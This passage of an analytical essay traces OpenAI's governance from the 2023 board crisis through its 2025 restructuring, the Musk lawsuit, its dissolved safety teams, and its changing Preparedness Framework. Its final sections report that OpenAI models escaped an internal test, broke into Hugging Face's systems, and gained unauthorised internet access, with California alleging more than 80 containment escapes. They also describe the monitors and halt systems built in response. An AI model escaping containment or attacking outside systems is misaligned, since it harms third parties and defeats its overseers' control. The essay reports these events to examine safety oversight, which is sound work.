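It is also less clear that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of their aim. Fried and Reiter point out that Altman stayed, while Murati and Sutskever, whom they count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. But Murati had campaigned for Altman's return, and either she or Sutskever might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened their departures. The reversal is much clearer at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors tried to end Zinger's sales and he now owns the right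 to continue them.

OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the company, while Ben & Jerry's directors never controlled their company's money or staff. Unilever used its legal powers to get around the Ben & Jerry's board, whereas OpenAI's board lost because employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. Both boards' plans backfired because they could not enforce their decisions, which is as much a sign that they had too little power as that they had too much.

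Two companies are too few to estimate how often such boards fail. Before their crises, Ben & Jerry's had operated with guardians for about 21 years and OpenAI's for-profit arm for almost five, which makes two breakdowns in roughly 26 combined years. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the small sample. They exclude companies such as Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation has aims close to its investors'. These exclusions make the comparison more precise but leave very little evidence. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes.

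Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had appointed the directors. They are probably right, but OpenAI chose independent directors so that somebody could put the mission ahead of the investors. Directors appointed that way would have avoided the crisis partly by not putting the mission first. Anthropic compromises by letting a large majority of its stockholders end its trustees' power, which limits both the damage the trustees can do and their ability to resist investors.

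### What the power to stop OpenAI was worth

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale confirmed. They could also have refused to take him back and let the company collapse. One director thought a collapse might be consistent with the mission, and that view was defensible because the Charter put humanity ahead of investors.

But destroying OpenAI would have improved safety only if it had prevented or delayed dangerous work, and it would mostly have moved that work to Microsoft. Most of the staff would have carried on there under Altman, using computers Microsoft already ran, and the nonprofit's board would have had no say.

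The directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for the dismissal, they gave the public almost no explanation, and their interim chief executive, Mira Murati, wanted Altman back. Toner later remarked that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew, without realising that she was the one who decided it. With Murati's support and a published list of examples, the board might have kept more of the staff. A board that blocked a single release, and could show that the model was dangerous, might do better still. The episode shows that a board with complete legal control can still lose within five days, but one case doesn't prove that employees will always overrule a cautious board.

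OpenAI did not rewrite any of its safety promises that week. The nonprofit kept its control, and by March 2024 the new board had added a whistleblower hotline, stricter rules on conflicts of interest and a committee on the mission. But Campbell was concerned that the new directors had less experience with safety than their predecessors, and they had seen what happened when the previous board fired Altman against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft. The board became a weaker check because the firing had proved so damaging, while no new evidence had made AI look less dangerous, so this was drift even though the legal documents stayed the same. Whether a similar board can restrain a company depends partly on who supplies the company's computers and where its engineers could go if they disagreed with the board.

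## OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation, 2024–2026

Less than a year after Altman's return, news broke that he planned to take control of the company away from the nonprofit. OpenAI formally proposed this in December 2024, dropped the plan in May 2025, and completed a different conversion that October under conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### The first plan and the retreat

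In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but the proposal did not list AI safety among these fields.

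OpenAI changed its structure to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. The structure was designed to restrict the board in this way, so that the Charter came ahead of investors' returns.

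Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and worried that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave it free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could object to the restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, which she coordinated with Rob Bonta of California. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Former employees joined other critics in the open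 letter *Not For Private Gain*, and twelve former employees told the court in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

By then OpenAI had changed its plan. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder in the new PBC. Altman and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said they had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps.

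### What investors had made conditional

Part of the $40 billion that the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to put into OpenAI in April 2025 depended on this conversion or a similar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports Altman's statement that SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion even after OpenAI gave up on ending the nonprofit's control. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him as saying that the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us".

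Altman had an incentive to sound confident about funding that week, but OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October with the nonprofit in control. Investors evidently wanted ordinary, uncapped shares much more than they wanted the nonprofit to give up control. The need for capital can explain why OpenAI dropped the caps, but not why it first proposed to end the nonprofit's control as well.

As a further reason for dropping the caps, Altman wrote that they had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is strange, because if competition keeps profits low, investors never reach their caps and lose nothing by having them. Removing the caps is only worthwhile if investors see a real chance of profits above them, which is the situation the caps were written for. OpenAI could reply that rivals were offering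 the same investors uncapped shares, so even a cap they were unlikely to reach made it harder to raise money. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the caps had stopped making sense.

### The terms of the settlement

The settlement consists of a memorandum that Bonta's office signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 and a statement of no objection that Jennings issued the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

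The foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the foundation would receive.

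The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The campaign group Not For Private Gain pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that two-thirds of the shareholders can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. These shareholders cannot choose the replacements. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the foundation's own board decides whether to give up its special shares. It must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto.

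The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This duty is much stronger than an ordinary PBC's, but the memorandum doesn't say exactly which issues count as safety and security. A decision to release a model clearly does, but Not For Private Gain regretted that lobbying is not explicitly covered. If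 the directors moved computing power from safety research to a popular product, they could plausibly call the move either a safety matter or a business one. Some of the Safety and Security Committee's powers are set out only in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

The nonprofit lost its special authority over AGI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence had excluded them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence. OpenAI can no longer decide alone when it has built AGI, because an independent panel of experts has to verify the claim.

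| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; can veto on safety |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No; at best the two are balanced | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's authority over AGI | Reserved to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Only through its general powers |
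| Profit above the old caps | All to the nonprofit | Divided among shareholders | About 26% to the foundation |

The nonprofit is formally weaker than it was in November 2023, when it controlled the whole company. But its old board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and most of the staff threatened to leave when the directors used it. The safety committee can block the release of a single model without dismissing anyone. Engineers would be less likely to resign over that, although the returns on their shares are no longer capped and a long delay would still lose them money.

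### An extra dollar of profit

Above the old caps, the nonprofit was entitled to the whole of each extra dollar. As a 26% shareholder it gets about 26 cents.

In return, the foundation now receives 26% of everything OpenAI pays out, whereas under the old rules it would have received only the amount above a threshold. If that threshold was $250 billion, the foundation gets more under the new rules when total payouts are below about $338 billion, and less when they are above it. With payouts of $300 billion, it gets $78 billion instead of $50 billion. With payouts of $5 trillion, it gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4.75 trillion.

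These figures are rough. Microsoft's cap was due to rise every year and OpenAI kept adding investors, so the real threshold was probably higher, which makes the exchange look better for the foundation. With a threshold of $500 billion, the foundation would be better off with the exchange if OpenAI were worth up to about $676 billion. The warrant would also help the foundation in the largest outcomes, by an amount outsiders can't calculate. But the foundation's 26% stake shrinks when OpenAI sells new shares to others, and by 2026 it was down to about 22.5%.

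The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. In Transformer's summary of his argument, the nonprofit was selling its claim on OpenAI's value in a future where AGI goes well and the company is worth trillions. Whether he is right depends on how likely that future is. The new terms give the nonprofit more than the old ones would in ordinary futures, but much less in the extraordinary ones that OpenAI had in mind when it promised the profit cap.

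Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution. At the October 2025 valuation, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. The concern is reasonable, but the old arrangement was worse in this respect, because a charity that gets almost nothing until profits pass $250 billion has even more reason to take risks in pursuit of enormous profits.

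### Who can enforce the company's purpose

Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC can sue it for neglecting its public purpose. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $500 billion, such as OpenAI, 2% is $10 billion. Shareholders with that much invested are unlikely to sue to make the company less profitable. Even if they did, courts usually defer to directors. Legal scholars therefore doubt that anyone will enforce a PBC's public purpose.

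A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and can dismiss company directors who neglect the mission. If it fails to do so, an attorney general can sue the foundation's own directors for breaching their duties to its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". The California memorandum is also a contract. Disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Under the December 2024 plan, an attorney general could not have supervised the company through the nonprofit, because the nonprofit would no longer have controlled it.

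The main weakness of this oversight is the limited information officials receive. California's officials can meet members of the foundation's board twice a year and senior executives every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least annually. Under the memorandum, the attorney general can also hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not to judge whether the committee was right to release a model. An official who suspected that the committee had approved a dangerous release under commercial pressure would have to find the evidence, and staff who could understand it, elsewhere. Both attorneys general are also elected, and their successors may care less about AI.

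### Musk v. Altman

As a donor who had given OpenAI about $38 million, Musk tried to enforce the founding promises by suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), he originally made 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the three he made on the nonprofit's behalf because he had no standing to sue for it. Four claims against the OpenAI defendants remained for trial. Musk dropped the two fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

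The first remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given money for a charitable purpose and that Altman and Brockman had abandoned that purpose. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. The second was unjust enrichment, the allegation that the defendants had profited from the breach. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

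OpenAI's lawyers answered that Elon Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce. They said he had supported a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, and had sued only after founding xAI, a competitor.

The case depended on whether Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust within the three-year limit. He said that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The finding did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against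 OpenAI* (2026) reported.

The court therefore never decided whether the donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's growth into a commercial company had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury's decision was "a substantive one", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). But the jurors stopped at the first question on their form, which concerned timing, so the verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

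Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He faces a difficult appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the date question was one of fact and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

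Musk's lawsuit matters here because drift is usually gradual. A donor who sues at the first small change will struggle to show that anyone has broken a promise, but one who waits until the change is unmistakable may find that the deadline to sue passed years earlier. Donors are therefore badly placed to enforce a founding promise, and Musk was especially so because he ran a rival company and had once wanted control of OpenAI for himself.

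### The foundation board's first year

When the conversion closed, the foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said that this overlap would avoid "fragmented governance". It also means that if the foundation wanted to replace the company's whole board, seven of its eight directors would be voting on their own dismissal. The California memorandum requires directors with both roles to take annual training on their separate duties. This may help honest directors who are confused about those duties, but it will do little about directors who are loyal to the company. The executives David Vélez and Robin Vince also joined OpenAI's boards.

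The settlement gave the foundation a year to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

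Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board. California's wording is slightly different, requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this meant that someone who was already a director in October 2025 would leave the company's board. The foundation linked Christiano's appointment to its commitments in general but did not say that it satisfied California's condition.

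Paul Christiano is a stronger choice for OpenAI's board than most of the alternatives. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI, and has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make this risk acceptably low. A company that only wanted someone to approve its decisions would be unlikely to choose him. But one new member does not control a committee, and his appointment is little evidence of how the committee will act when a release is worth billions of dollars.

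The most detailed outside assessment is an advocacy statement from Not For Private Gain. Its signatories include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers who had campaigned against the conversion. In November 2025 they called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. They listed five signs of good faith to look for over the following year: directors who took their two roles seriously, a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, an independent chief executive for the foundation, full-time staff for the safety committee, and more openness with the public. Christiano's appointment clearly meets the call for a new director with relevant expertise. Full-time staff for the safety committee may matter more, because part-time directors cannot check the work of thousands of employees alone.

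### Applying the tests of drift

OpenAI defends the conversion on three grounds. The first is that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and Altman thought it might eventually need trillions. The second is that the conversion made the nonprofit rich. The nonprofit had raised $137 million in cash donations in its early years, and now held shares worth about a thousand times as much. The third is that the nonprofit kept control. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and announced that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

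The first part deserves the most weight. A careful developer that can't pay for computing soon stops being a frontier developer, and the entry argument then fails for a different reason. The second is true but mostly irrelevant, because OpenAI promised to put humanity ahead of investors when it made decisions. A large charitable budget doesn't replace that promise, though money spent on AI safety may do good. The third is half true, because the nonprofit kept its veto over safety and its power over appointments but gave up direct control of everything else.

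OpenAI gave up two commitments that people had relied on, the caps on investors' returns and the nonprofit's authority over AGI. It had presented both as reasons to trust it, and had cited the nonprofit's authority to the Senate. It replaced the caps with a shareholding for the nonprofit that would pay much less if OpenAI made the enormous profits the caps were designed for, and it replaced the authority over AGI with nothing comparable. Its reasons were the price of computing, investors' preferences and the number of competitors, none of which was evidence that AI had become less dangerous. Both changes count as drift, even if OpenAI was right that it could not otherwise have raised the money.

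The nonprofit kept its control over safety decisions. In some ways that control became stronger, because it now includes an explicit power to halt a release and is backed by a contract that a state can enforce. But OpenAI had proposed to give this control up, and it changed its mind while two attorneys general who could challenge the conversion were reviewing it. OpenAI may also have had a selfish reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. The attorneys general had authority over the conversion only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. A developer that had started as a PBC could have loosened the same commitments without their review.

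## OpenAI's safety teams, rules and pauses, 2023–2026

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI made its most measurable promise about its own work, which was to dedicate computing power to the problem over four years, equal to "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

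### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI admitted in the same announcement that it had no way to stop a superintelligent AI from "going rogue". It also invited machine learning researchers to apply, and the promised chips were a good reason to do so.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to 20%. Six people familiar with the team's work said that it got far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. Murati was among the people who made those decisions.

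One of the six said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, for example, the team might have expected to use 20,000 of them throughout the four years, or only 5,000 on average if the 20% was a total for the whole period. OpenAI could also have delayed nearly all of it until the fourth year. Because the promise covered only chips secured by July 2023, alignment's share of OpenAI's chips would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI had a million chips by 2027, even 20,000 would be only 2% of them.

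OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its best defence is that it promised the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". In August 2024 Altman went further, writing that OpenAI was committed, as it had said in July 2023, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

OpenAI's original promise was for research on controlling systems that did not exist yet. Altman's version instead covered safety efforts across the company, which could include the filters that stop ChatGPT from explaining how to make a bomb. OpenAI needs those filters anyway to sell ChatGPT. His version may have covered more chips, since it wasn't limited to those secured by July 2023, but he gave no figures.

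If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI first broke the promise and then weakened it by describing it differently. This looks like drift because nobody had found that superintelligent AI would be easier to control than OpenAI thought in 2023.

### Resignations and closed teams

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly.

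Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever stopped working with the team then, and nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments about chips. If they are right, the crisis weakened OpenAI's safety research as well as its board. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI never seriously tried to keep the promise.

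Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing the models under development over theorizing about future ones. This could be an honest change of method, although the Superalignment team had also planned experiments on real models, such as deliberately training misaligned models to check whether its techniques detected them.

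Other people who left may have kept complaints to themselves. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back a former employee's vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

OpenAI moved the remaining members of the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people, to other parts of the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research but left for Anthropic that August, as Leike had in May.

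OpenAI has since closed two more teams. One, AGI Readiness, advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. The team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned because he wanted to publish more freely and work on policy from outside the industry. He thought no developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. OpenAI put the team's economists under its chief economist and spread the remaining members among other teams.

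The second was Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, less than a year and a half after creating it, and called this a routine reorganisation. It reassigned the members and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded a third team, Preparedness, in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had advertised for a head of preparedness, whose work would feed directly into release decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

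The *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the restructuring, lists Superalignment and these three as a pattern of dissolved safety teams. The list is less damning than it looks, because Mission Alignment did little safety research and a company can break up a team without ending its work. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate group would. But a separate team has a leader who can argue for its budget, and Superalignment suffered when it lost Sutskever. To judge the closures, outsiders would need to know how many people and chips OpenAI devoted to safety before and after each one.

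### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI described the framework as a living document in its *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).

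In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these ratings with two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier to follow, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and began tracking whether a model could speed up AI research. By November 2026 it had added more rules outside the framework.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Added by November 2026 |
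|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Risk must be medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk from a High model | Safety review before staff use a model, and another before release |
| During development | Risk must be high or lower after safeguards | A Critical model needs safeguards even if OpenAI never releases it | Training without live internet access, monitoring and a central halt |
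| Who decides | Executives; the board can reverse them | Executives, advised by an internal group; a board committee oversees them | The same bodies |
| If a rival is careless | No special rule | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No new rule |

The newer test for release depends more on judgement. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, OpenAI won't release a model rated High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior executives can approve or reject its advice. These executives are also accountable for sales lost when a release is late, so the foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, is an important check on them.

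OpenAI's most controversial change allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company also promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

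There is a reasonable argument for this. Suppose a rival releases a model without safeguards that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If OpenAI holds back an equally capable model for three more months of testing, the novice can use the rival's, so OpenAI loses customers and the delay protects almost nobody.

But OpenAI would be judging how much protection the delay offered while it was losing those customers. Being more protective than a rival with no safeguards is also a low standard. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would lower the requirements of all the others. The clause also lets OpenAI relax its rules without evidence that its models have become safer. It permits drift in advance, although OpenAI would at least have to announce that it was using the clause.

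OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework voluntarily, but laws now cover some of the same issues. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026), describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only in some cases. Many of the rules for internal models therefore remained voluntary commitments that OpenAI could change.

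### The mission statement loses "safely"

In its 2023 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 tax return, it described the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2026) used the same wording as the 2024 return in its June public policy agenda.

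The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses the company of quietly dropping safety from its mission. OpenAI could fairly reply that the mission sentence in its 2018 Charter didn't contain "safely" either, and that an AI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit all of humanity. No safety rule changed when OpenAI dropped the word. Its removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because the company was by then preparing to give investors uncapped shares.

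The wording matters, though, because since October 2025 the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. Having the word "safely" in the mission would have helped a director who wanted to delay a profitable release.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

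On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained on a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models were aligned.

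OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the July incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

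The evidence about Astra tested the strictest rule in the Preparedness Framework. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. In July, Fortune (2026) reported safety experts' concern that OpenAI might have crossed this line. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. In mid-August, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules, while much of the other work remained paused.

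On a strict reading of the rule, OpenAI should have halted all of Astra's development on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that the rule applies only once a model has reached the threshold, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it was sure Astra had done so. Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI itself chose between them. On 10 September it introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks that used GPT-6 Astra (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), nine days after it first gave a model its highest danger rating. The framework permits such a release if the safeguards are strong enough.

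The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitors detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

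OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the company abandoned the affected run, planned a new one with more alignment training, and did not rule out further pauses. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal.

These pauses were a real sacrifice for OpenAI, because its engineers and chips are expensive and its close rivals kept working. They were also short, lasting long enough to repair particular faults, and nobody outside the company decided whether the repairs were good enough.

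### The postponed stock-market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. On 11 September, Altman said it would not list that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

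Altman's reasoning is sensible. A listed company has to explain an expensive pause to thousands of investors who can quickly sell their shares. But the postponement is weak evidence that OpenAI put safety first, because it might have waited anyway. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after it listed and then fallen quickly. Markets were still unsettled in September.

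### The new rules of November 2026

OpenAI collected its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The document divides a model's life into three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

1. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without live internet access. It monitors everything the model does, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find weaknesses.
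2. Staff may then use the model for ordinary work, with access to the internet and the company's own code and messages. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.
3. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

To address its slow response in September, OpenAI built Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs. Frontier research models also stop if Control Room fails. OpenAI also said it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens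 model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI has been less definite about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework to formalize these practices. A written argument can expose bad reasoning, but it restrains a developer only if someone independent can reject it.

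OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders more information and access. In September it started a voluntary process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, beginning with six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). In November it announced embedded assessments, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

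### Recovery, reaction or response to regulators

OpenAI became more careful in the second half of 2026. It may have been returning to its earlier caution, reacting to a frightening incident, or trying to satisfy regulators, and its later behaviour should differ depending on which explanation is right.

Regulators gave OpenAI reasons to act. California announced an investigation into the July incident in early September, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents in October. On 16 November Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. He blamed the incident on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). The state alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues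 OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and that the company stonewalled its investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI complained that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

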